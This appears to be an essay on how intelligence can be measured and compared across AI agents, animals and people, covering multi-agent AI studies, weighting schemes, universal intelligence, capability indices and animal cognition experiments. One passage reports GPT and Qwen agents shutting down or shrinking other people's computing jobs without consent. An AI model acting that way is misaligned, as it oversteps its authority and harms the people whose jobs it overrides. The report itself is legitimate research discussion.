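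In the team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. Catching sepsis conflicts with saving money, because treating more patients costs more, so the team did worse on the first goal but better on the second. Calling this a failure assumes that the single agent balanced the two goals correctly, which is reasonable when lives are at stake.

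Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. That figure is probably less certain than it looks, because another AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

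Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part. The study covered only Claude models, but even among them the gap was hard to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender, which a test of an agent working alone would not have revealed.

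The agents in those teams had a common task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who need the same resource. They compared a team in which each person had an agent with a single agent acting for everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 include these:

| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
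| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Getting software fixes in before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The reasons differed from task to task. When more agents shared the computing budget, a smaller proportion of them acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% did in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message one another (81%, compared with about 70% on the same runs). When agents arranged a shared food order or a trip, one of them often completed the purchase before reading a message it had already received.

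When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call, the team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. The team's low score without these instructions evidently understated the agents' ability.

The comparison also scores each agent on the value to everyone, although its task was to serve one person. GPT and Qwen agents sharing the computing budget shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, although the owners of those jobs probably wouldn't have considered the result better.

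Agents with the same goal can do worse as a group when they all reason the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one of which could complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine chose the larger service, the group completed six jobs instead of eight. The experimenters gave the agents random numbers to help them spread out. In two of the models tested, agents chose each service about equally often whether all nine received the same number or each received a different one, but groups given different numbers completed more jobs. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning avoided the emptier road, which would have been sensible for one driver if the others had taken it.

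### Individual fit and group fit

The measure of fit can apply to an individual or a group. When an investigator measures an individual's fit, the other agents are part of the environment, so the investigator has to specify who they are and what they do. To measure a group's fit, the investigator treats the members as one agent, chooses a goal for the whole group, and compares its result with that of the best known group.

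A high individual fit does not guarantee a high group fit, or the reverse. In the courtyard with 5 rich patches, a player who often joined other people's finds could have a high individual fit while lowering the group's. Averaging the members' choices does not give the group's fit either. The nine agents' groups differed in how the choices combined, even though the services' shares of the choices were almost the same.

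We can measure what a member adds to a group by replacing it and seeing how the group's result changes. If eight agents have all chosen the larger service, a ninth that chooses the smaller one raises the total from six jobs to seven. If the eight have already split six and two, the ninth adds nothing whatever it does. An agent's contribution, like its fit, therefore depends on what the other agents do.

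Some abilities appear only in groups. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* describes experiments in which shoals of fish tracked a moving target area. Each fish needed only simple information of its own and cues such as the positions of other fish, without having to work out how conditions were shifting across the water. In *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) argue that human intelligence must also be explained partly at the level of the group. People infer what others know and intend, take on complementary roles, and combine their knowledge into solutions that none of them had alone.

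It makes sense to call a group intelligent if it meets the same conditions as an intelligent individual, which means that it pursues a goal as a group and recovers its fit when the environment changes. The players who were paid according to the group's total had a common goal, but the agents sharing a computing budget did not. The agents' combined score reflects the rules of the shared system more than the intelligence of any single agent or of the group.

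An individual's intelligence shows in how it responds when the agents around it change. An investigator can test this by keeping the task the same and replacing the other agents, for instance by putting a habitual copier among people who all copy. The Minecraft players adjusted how much they copied without being told to, whereas the AI teams improved most reliably after experimenters gave them new roles or instructions. Part of the AI teams' recovery was therefore due to the people who designed those changes.

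## Turning performance in many environments into a ranking

Fit measures how well an agent does in one environment for one goal, but people also want to know which of two agents is more intelligent overall. Suppose investigators test three agents, P, Q and R, in the same three environments. Each score could be the agent's fit on arrival or its fit after a set time to adjust, which is closer to what intelligence requires.

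| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, Q leads P, but P leads if the first environment counts three times as much as each of the others. If the second and third environments share the remaining weight equally, P overtakes Q once the first has more than 40% of the total. The nine scores provide no basis for choosing one set of weights over another.

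P and Q each do at least as well as R in every environment and better in at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it lets us rank R below both without choosing weights for the environments. No weights can put R ahead, though R would tie with P if the second environment got all the weight.

Dominance leaves P and Q unranked. Chen notes that Carnap distinguished comparative concepts, such as "warmer", from quantitative ones, such as temperature. Dominance gives a comparative concept of intelligence that applies to some pairs of agents, but an overall score requires weights.

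Even with agreed weights, the ranking can change, because the best known result in each environment sets the top of its scale. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, P leads Q by 0.675 to 0.625. If a fourth agent then sets a record in the first environment, twice as far above chance as the old one, every other agent's fit there halves, and Q leads by 0.475 to 0.45, although neither P nor Q has changed. R still comes last, because rescaling an environment does not change the order of the agents within it.

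Weights are easiest to defend when they come from a purpose. If the agents are sheepdogs and a farmer does 60% of the work on open hills, where P excels, P is the better dog for that farm. Q is the better dog for a neighbour who works mostly in a yard. The two farmers do not disagree about the dogs, but neither has found out which dog is more intelligent, because a general ranking needs weights that do not depend on the work of a particular farm.

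### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

Equal weights look neutral, and they give a clear winner for three environments. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, cover the case where every possible environment has equal weight.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with a person who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. If all eight histories count equally, every rule is right half the time, so someone who expects tomorrow to be like today does no better than someone who expects the opposite.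 Because no strategy beats chance here, fit is undefined, as it is for a fair roulette wheel.

This result does not show that all agents are equally intelligent. Giving every history the same weight means assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Lattimore and Hutter point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that after a thousand years of blue skies, a person who made this assumption would think a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that equal weighting puts the vast majority of the weight on nearly random cases, because there are so many of them. The theorems also do not apply to the table, where equal weights cover only three environments that somebody chose.

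Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems are a reason to weight all problems equally. He uses them to show that a method's performance depends on how closely it is aligned with the problems it is used on. If it beats random choice on some problems, it must do worse by the same total on the rest. A defender of a method therefore has to argue that the likely problems are ones on which it does well, not just that real problems are not all equally likely.

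Wolpert also argues that every method would tie again if we averaged over all possible ways of weighting the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average needs as much justification as the first one did. Similarly, in the table, Q beats P under 62.5% of all possible sets of weights if each set counts equally, but counting them equally is itself a choice of weights.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion that needs no weights: any method that learns from data alone fails in some environment where another method succeeds. No such method can come first everywhere, so any overall ranking of them has to favour some environments over others.

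### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known general weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's universal intelligence as its performance in all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *π* is the agent, *E* is the set of environments, and *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K(μ)* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

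Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, which would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

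An agent that prefers simple explanations will sometimes fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Giving simple environments more weight keeps such traps from lowering a sensible agent's score by much.

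The definition gives plausible results for some machines. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. But nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. A practical test would use a sample of environments and an approximate measure of complexity.

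The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. If one machine needs 10 bits to describe the first environment in the table and 12 for each of the others, the weights are in the ratio 4:1:1, and P leads Q by 0.75 to 0.62. If another machine needs 10 bits for the second environment and 12 for each of the others, Q leads P by 0.67 to 0.50.

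Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But even a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" because the ranking depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine. They took AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine, and built an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and other agents score close to 1. By similar means, they could bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that does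 nothing, as close as they liked to the top score.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call some of them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a machine to imitate some standard machine with a short program, but then someone must choose the standard. The requirement is also weak. One of their rigged machines needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine, yet it makes AIXI follow almost any chosen rule until AIXI's expected reward falls below one in a thousand. An agent that does much better than another in nearly all simple environments will probably rank higher on most ordinary machines, but the ranking of two closely matched agents could depend on the machine.

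Leike and Hutter also proved that dominance disappears when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. R and P would act differently at some moment, and one can design an environment that leads both agents to that moment, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as R does and nothing to any other. R beats P in that environment, so P no longer dominates R. The earlier finding that P dominates R didn't depend on weights, but it did depend on a limited list of environments, and investigators have to justify what they put on that list.

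### Agents in their contexts

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) reject the search for general weights. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, surroundings and other agents.

Their main example is about three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to get from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, but the street grid is so regular that he eventually arrives. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. If the three are equally ill, the notebook, the streets and the woods explain why some find their way better than others.

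Barack and Jaegle count a part of the context as belonging to the intelligent system if, roughly, the agent could not do the task without it and other kinds of task do not need it. Otto needs both oxygen and the street grid to navigate, but only the street grid counts, because he also needs oxygen to play tennis or do arithmetic.

They conclude that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable, meaning that it has no common scale. In one example, Fred is a master maker of stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George, in the year 3000, presses buttons on a machine that makes tool parts. George makes far better tools with less effort and would beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but Fred would win on a test of the skills his own world demands. Raising both in George's world would not settle which of them is more intelligent, because Fred's success depended partly on traits, such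 as willingness to obey a master for years, that might not help him there.

The argument does not justify such a strong conclusion. A disposition can depend on surroundings without being a property of them. Sugar dissolves only in a liquid, but chemists attribute solubility to the sugar and can compare its solubility with that of salt in the same amount of water. Barack and Jaegle raise this problem themselves, noting that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen although carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They admit that their test for what to include will not settle every case.

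Even if Barack and Jaegle are right about what intelligence belongs to, investigators can still put two agents in the same context and see which does better. Barack and Jaegle accept such comparisons, as well as overall rankings from anyone who states how to combine the results. They deny only that a single ranking could cover all agents, contexts and tasks without such a choice. Ranking P against Q requires that choice, but R can be ranked below both in the environments tested without it.

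They also allow that performance on one test may in fact predict performance elsewhere, though it need not. If it often does, the choice of weights matters much less.

### Abilities that go together

When the agents that do well in one environment also tend to do well in others, most sets of weights produce similar rankings. If the agents rank in the same order in every environment, each agent dominates all those below it, and the weights don't affect the ranking.

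People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, and psychologists call the factor that summarises these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik looked for the same pattern in other species in their 2017 review, *The evolution of general intelligence*. They found the evidence consistent with a general factor in rodents and primates, because individuals that did well on one learning or problem-solving task tended to do well on others. But they warned that researchers must do more to establish that this statistical factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates.

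Their warning matters because correlations can have many causes. Sick or frightened mice may do badly in every maze, which would produce a general factor even if healthy, calm mice had quite separate abilities. Still, these findings count against the view that every ability is so specialised that success at one task cannot help predict success at another.

A general factor within a species does not provide a scale for comparing species. Marmosets wait longer for food than tamarins do, while tamarins travel further for it. If the more persistent animals in each species were better at both waiting and travelling, we could rank the individuals within each species, but the ranking of the two species would still depend on how much weight we gave waiting relative to travelling. Burkart and colleagues' evidence is therefore good support for a common scale within a species, but weaker support for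 one that covers both a mouse and a monkey.

### A single scale for AI systems

AI systems provide another test of whether one scale can work, because developers try many of them on the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, combines the results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version that uses 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, meaning that they no longer separate the best models.

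The index borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a statistical model estimates a capability *C* for each AI model *m* and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark *b*. With a slope *a* for how sharply a benchmark separates models, the expected score is

$$s(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

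For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 170 should score 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 170, they should score 12% and 50%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions are circular, but the statistical model can estimate capability and difficulty together, without anyone setting the difficulties in advance. Two models need not have taken the same set of benchmarks. If one has taken the first and second benchmarks and the other the second and third, their results on the second connect all three.

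The index works to some extent as a general scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the calculation used no dates. Such a regular trend would be surprising if scores on different benchmarks were mostly unrelated. However, this evidence is limited because developers may be aiming at many of the same benchmarks.

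Estimating difficulty from the data does not remove the problem of weights. If the index included twenty mathematics benchmarks and one on household tasks, a model good at mathematics would have an advantage, however carefully Epoch AI estimated the difficulties. The choice of benchmarks therefore has much the same effect as the explicit weights in the table. This choice matters most when two models are close on the index.

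The size of a gap on the index also needs careful interpretation, because the units are a convention. One can fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water, but these values do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that putting a number on a model's ability tempts people to read such ratios into it, whether or not they correspond to anything about the models. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

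A single number also hides how unevenly a model performs across tasks. GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The difference in difficulty can explain this gap. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into expected scores, but they cannot show that a model is unusually good at one kind of task for its overall level. Epoch AI also has fewer results for smaller models because it gives priority to testing the most advanced ones.

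The single scale has a further problem when the comparison includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added human results and found that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value is correct for both. It proposes scoring each test-taker on four abilities instead of one, which can represent the difference between a person and a machine more accurately. But when one agent is ahead of another on two abilities and behind on the other two, ranking them overall again requires deciding how much each ability counts, as it did for P and Q.

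## Comparing animals with people

Some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for machines, and in a few experiments animals likewise seem to do better than people. In the best-known experiment, pigeons did better than university students on a probability puzzle. Galesic used this result to argue for defining intelligence as fit with the environment.

The Monty Hall problem is a puzzle named after the host of an American game show. A contestant picks one of three closed doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors, always one without the prize. The contestant can then stay with the first choice or switch to the remaining door.

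In the Monty Hall problem, switching doors wins two times in three. The contestant's first choice is right one time in three, and in that case switching loses. Otherwise the prize is behind one of the other two doors, and the host has to open the one without it, so switching wins. If there are eight doors and the host opens six, switching wins seven times in eight.

Most people faced with the Monty Hall dilemma stay with their first door. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, report that 79 to 87% did so in studies across several cultures. People tend to think that the two doors still closed must be equally likely to hide the prize. That belief alone would make them indifferent between staying and switching, but they also expect to regret a loss more if they switched away from the winning door.

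### Pigeons against students

Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, tested pigeons on a version of the Monty Hall problem, with three lit keys as the doors. After a hungry pigeon pecked one key, all three went dark for a second. The key it had pecked and one other then lit up again, and if the pigeon pecked the winning key, it got a few seconds' access to grain. Six pigeons did up to 100 trials a day. They switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% on the thirtieth.

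Another six pigeons played with the odds reversed, so that staying won two times in three. Their switching fell from 30% to 4% in 15 days. For six more, the computer switched off one of the other keys at random, even if it was the winning one, so staying and switching each won one time in three. Four of these birds ended up staying almost every time, one always switched, and one never settled on a strategy. No strategy beats any other in this version, so fit is undefined, and Herbranson and Schroeder suspect that the birds formed habits from early lucky wins.

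Twelve students played the same game on a touchscreen, with no story about doors or prizes. Over 200 trials, the six who faced the normal odds switched on 57% of the first 50 and 66% of the last 50. The six who faced the reversed odds still switched on 28% of trials at the end.

The students' choices resemble probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Someone who switches two times in three wins 56% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who always switches. People may match because they are looking for a pattern that would let them win every time.

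The measure of fit takes a simple form here. An agent that switches on a share *s* of trials wins (1 + *s*)/3 of them. Random choice wins half, and always switching wins two-thirds, so

$$F=2s-1$$

By the end, the pigeons had a fit of 0.93 and the students 0.31, but the pigeons had played more than 2,500 times and the students only 200. The students had improved little over their last 150 trials, so more practice might not have helped them much, but the experiment did not test this. The average for six students is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45 to 86%.

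### The pigeons' lead shrinks

Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began switching on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. Both groups switched about 70% of the time, according to a later summary, and only some individuals in either group came close to always switching. When the researchers raised switching's chance of winning to 90%, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly every time. Mazur and Kahlbaugh conclude that one main difficulty for both species is noticing the difference in odds between the two choices.

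Stagner, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall trained six pigeons on a task much like Herbranson and Schroeder's (*The Monty Hall dilemma in pigeons*, 2013). The birds switched 62% of the time after 30 sessions and 79% after 70. The researchers tested no people, but Stagner judged that pigeons learned to switch only slightly more often than humans (*Investigation of the Monty Hall Dilemma in Pigeons and Rats*, 2013).

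The Kentucky birds also differed greatly from one another. One came to peck the middle key first on every trial, then switched if the right-hand key lit up and stayed if the left-hand key did. It switched half the time, apparently because it avoided the left-hand key rather than because it had misjudged the odds.

In *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018) studied 264 students, 24 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus macaques. The monkeys and 100 of the students played a computer game in which three or eight green circles stood for the doors. The researchers told the students only how to move the cursor and which sounds meant right and wrong. All three species learned to switch at high rates. The students switched more often and sooner than the capuchins.

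Five of the macaques had played a different version of the game at least six years earlier, in a study where only three of seven macaques came to switch most of the time. These five now switched much more consistently. In the new version, a border appeared around the player's first choice, which may have made it easier to see that the two choices belonged together.

Afterwards the students, including the 164 who had done unrelated computer tasks, answered the puzzle on paper. Of the 162 who did not already know it, only 32 chose to switch. Playing hundreds of rounds of the game had made no clear difference to their answers.

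Students can transfer what they learn between versions of the game. In *Perceptions and Probabilities*, Southern, Stagner Bodily and colleagues (2022) gave students 20 trials with three squares, then 20 with eight, then 20 more with three. Switching won two times in three throughout, but students switched more when there were eight squares, and the improvement carried over when the number went back to three.

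The table shows the results for which exact figures are available. The formula for fit also holds for the eight-door version.

| Test | Who took it | Practice | Switched | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbranson and Schroeder | 6 pigeons | 30 days | 96% | 0.93 |
| Herbranson and Schroeder | 6 students | 200 trials | 66% | 0.31 |
| Stagner and colleagues | 6 pigeons | 30 sessions | 62% | 0.24 |
| Stagner and colleagues | the same 6 pigeons | 70 sessions | 79% | 0.58 |
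| Watzek and colleagues, on paper | 162 students | one answer | 20% | −0.60 |

Format and experience matter at least as much as species in these comparisons. Students from the same university did much worse than chance on paper but close to the best possible in the wordless game. In that game, the students and the monkeys differed only a little. After about the same amount of training, the two groups of pigeons differed slightly more from each other than Herbranson and Schroeder's pigeons did from their students.

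### What the game measures

A person given the Monty Hall problem on paper gets one chance and has to work out the answer from the rules, while a player in the game can ignore the rules and learn from experience which of two responses is rewarded more often. The Kentucky apparatus gave food after 67% of switches and 33% of stays, without hiding a prize behind any key. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma* objected that experiments like Herbranson and Schroeder's are really about probability matching, and that the researchers had gone for "the sexy Monty Hall association".

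The objection is fair, though Herbranson and Schroeder partly anticipate it. They suggest that people try to calculate the odds and get them wrong, while pigeons keep track of what happens. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected his colleagues' proofs that switching is better and accepted the answer only after seeing a computer simulate the game many times.

People can learn to switch without understanding why it works. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) reports that practice makes people more sensitive to the odds but does not improve their reasoning about them. In Watzek's study, the students who switched on paper did not seem to understand the problem better than those who stayed. About 28% of each group wrote that the two doors were equally likely to win. The clearest difference was that 38% of those who stayed said they trusted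 their intuition, compared with 9% of those who switched.

A pigeon that visits similar feeding places thousands of times can learn the odds by trial and error, but a contestant who will play only once has to work them out by reasoning. The experiments show that pigeons can learn the odds well through repeated trials, but leave open whether any pigeon could reason them out.

### Chimpanzee memory and the effect of practice

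Unequal practice was also the main issue in a dispute over whether chimpanzees have better memories than people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, of Kyoto University, tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen and turned into white squares about a fifth of a second later. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. He was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

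Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised the task matched his accuracy, and a year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had surpassed it. Matsuzawa has suggested that human ancestors lost some of this kind of memory as they gained language. If so, untrained people should do worse than untrained chimpanzees, but this task can't test that prediction because chimpanzees must learn the numerals before they can take it.

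The later results remove the evidence that chimpanzees can reach a level people cannot, but they do not show that the two species learn equally fast or remember in the same way. Ayumu also did better than his mother, so his score is weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. A better comparison would train many chimpanzees and people from the start and record how each individual improves.

### One intelligence or many

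In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that all vertebrates are equally intelligent except humans, whom he set apart because of language. He attributed the apparent differences between other species to the context of the tests, such as how well a species can perceive the task, how well it can make the necessary movements and how much it values the reward. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, defends the hypothesis and describes many abilities and biases that pigeons seem to share with people.

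In one of Zentall's examples, rats rivalled monkeys at learning to learn when the task used smells instead of objects. Monkeys that learned to choose between one pair of objects after another got better at learning new pairs. After about 60 pairs, they needed only one trial with a new pair to choose correctly 98% of the time on the next trial. Rats reached only about 75% on a similar series, which suggested that they were less intelligent, but they improved much faster when other researchers used smells.

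Pigeons learned little when they had to peck the odd one out of three coloured keys. They learned quickly with five keys and very quickly with 25, although the chance of guessing correctly fell from 33% with three keys to 4% with 25. The odd colour probably stood out better among more keys of the same colour. An experimenter who had stopped at three keys might have concluded that pigeons cannot do the task.

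Zentall admits that nobody can be sure they have found the best conditions for a species. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can answer any failure by asking for another version of the test. Zentall therefore recommends treating the hypothesis as a challenge to experimenters, which is sensible advice but a much weaker claim than Macphail's.

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that there is no "one cognition", because abilities evolve in response to particular demands, often independently of one another. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but do not seem especially good at learning from other crows. Dogs are very good at following human gestures but cooperate poorly with each other, and wolves are better at using physical clues to find hidden food.

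Bräuer and colleagues also cite the pigeons' success at the Monty Hall game as a case of animals outperforming people, but they don't mention the later studies, which weaken the example. If pigeons were especially good at learning odds, that ability should have appeared in more than one laboratory.

Since both views recommend designing tests to suit the animal, the same result can support either. Researchers gave fish and primates two plates of the same food, and took one particular plate away if the animal ate from the other first. Cleaner fish did better than chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins. These fish eat parasites off other fish and face a similar choice between fish that will stay and fish that will leave, so their success looks like a specialised ability. But capuchins learned the task readily when the researchers coloured the food instead of the plates, as Macphail would have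 expected.

### Evidence that would decide between them

If Macphail was right, gaps between species should close once researchers make tests fairer by matching the senses, movements and rewards involved. But if Bräuer and colleagues are right, some gaps should remain, and researchers should be able to predict which ones from each species' way of life.

Seed-storing birds would make a good test of Macphail's hypothesis. Some can remember more than 100 hiding places for months, far more than an average person could. A researcher could compare a storing species with a close relative that does not store food, testing both on memory for places and memory for colours. If the storer does better on both, it may just have been hungrier. But if the storer is better at remembering places and its relative is better at remembering colours, hunger alone cannot explain the result. A defender of Macphail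 could still attribute the result to differences in eyesight, so the researcher would need to check that both species can tell the colours and places apart, and then repeat the test in several formats. Finding the same pattern in other, unrelated pairs of species would be strong evidence against Macphail's hypothesis.

The marmosets and tamarins in the patience experiments come close to this pattern, because one species waited longer for food and the other travelled further for it. But those experiments measured what the animals were willing to do, which may differ from what they could do.

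Errors can also help in comparing species, because two species may get the same score in different ways. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (Scarf and Colombo, 2020) compared pigeons and monkeys that had learned to put pictures in order by the number of items in them. On pairs of larger, unfamiliar numbers, the monkeys were right 74.0% of the time and the pigeons 73.6%. Both did better when the numbers were further apart, and worse when their ratio was closer to one. In another task, pigeons and baboons learned to tell four-letter English words from nonsense. Both tended to mistake "DNOE" for a word after learning "DONE", as human readers do.

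But the pigeons were much slower. They took over a year to learn number lists that were simpler than those the monkeys learned in a few months. They sometimes needed two years or more to learn between 26 and 58 words, while the baboons learned between 81 and 308 in six weeks. Macphail denied that species differ in either kind or speed. Scarf and Colombo conclude that he was right about kind on these tasks but wrong about speed. They think better training is extremely unlikely to remove the difference.

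That may be too confident. In the Kentucky experiment, pigeons that had to peck 20 times to make their first choice reached 70% switching in an average of 6 sessions, while those that pecked once took 38.5. If such a small change can make learning six times faster, training time is a poor guide to ability until researchers have tried several procedures. Scarf and Colombo's tasks are also a poor test of the view of Bräuer and colleagues, because neither pigeons nor baboons need English spelling in the wild.

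### Clever Hans

An unsuitable test can hide an animal's ability, but a careless one can also lead people to credit it with an ability it does not have. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that observers first suspected a hoax. But the horse could perform without his trainer present, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

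The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for small changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not avoid giving these cues even when he tried to control his own face. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was exceptionally good at reading people, which is a more useful skill for a horse. Mitchell recommends similar controls for tests of AI.

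Similar behaviour can also have different origins. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee drag a box under an out-of-reach banana, climb up and grab it. Many people took this as a sign of insight. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana then hung in one corner and the box stood in another, a pigeon pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. Someone who knows only the final performance therefore cannot tell whether the chimpanzee had insight.

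Herbranson and Schroeder ran a control of this kind when they reversed the odds so that staying won more often than switching. In a real game show the prize does not move, so staying can never be the better choice if the host always opens an empty door. If the pigeons had relied on that fact, they should have kept switching when the odds changed. They learned to stay, which suggests that the food they received had guided their choices all along.

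## Judging artificial agents by human benchmarks

Researchers can explain a pigeon's choices without asking how a person would solve the same problem, but people who test AI systems usually start by comparing them with humans. They give the systems exams written for people, compare the scores, and often treat the human level as the threshold for intelligence. Some critics reply that we can learn nothing about machines from tests made for people. Both positions treat several practices as one, when each should be assessed separately.

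### Four ways of using people as a standard

| Practice | Example | Ecological verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on human tasks | Having a model repair a company's software | Acceptable if the agent will face such tasks |
| Using human scores as the yardstick | Reporting that a model beat 90% of candidates | Acceptable as one reference point |
| Requiring human mechanisms | Denying that a model can add because it uses an unfamiliar method | Unacceptable, unless the goal includes working as people do |
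| Defining intelligence by human abilities | Calling a system intelligent once it matches an educated adult | Unacceptable |

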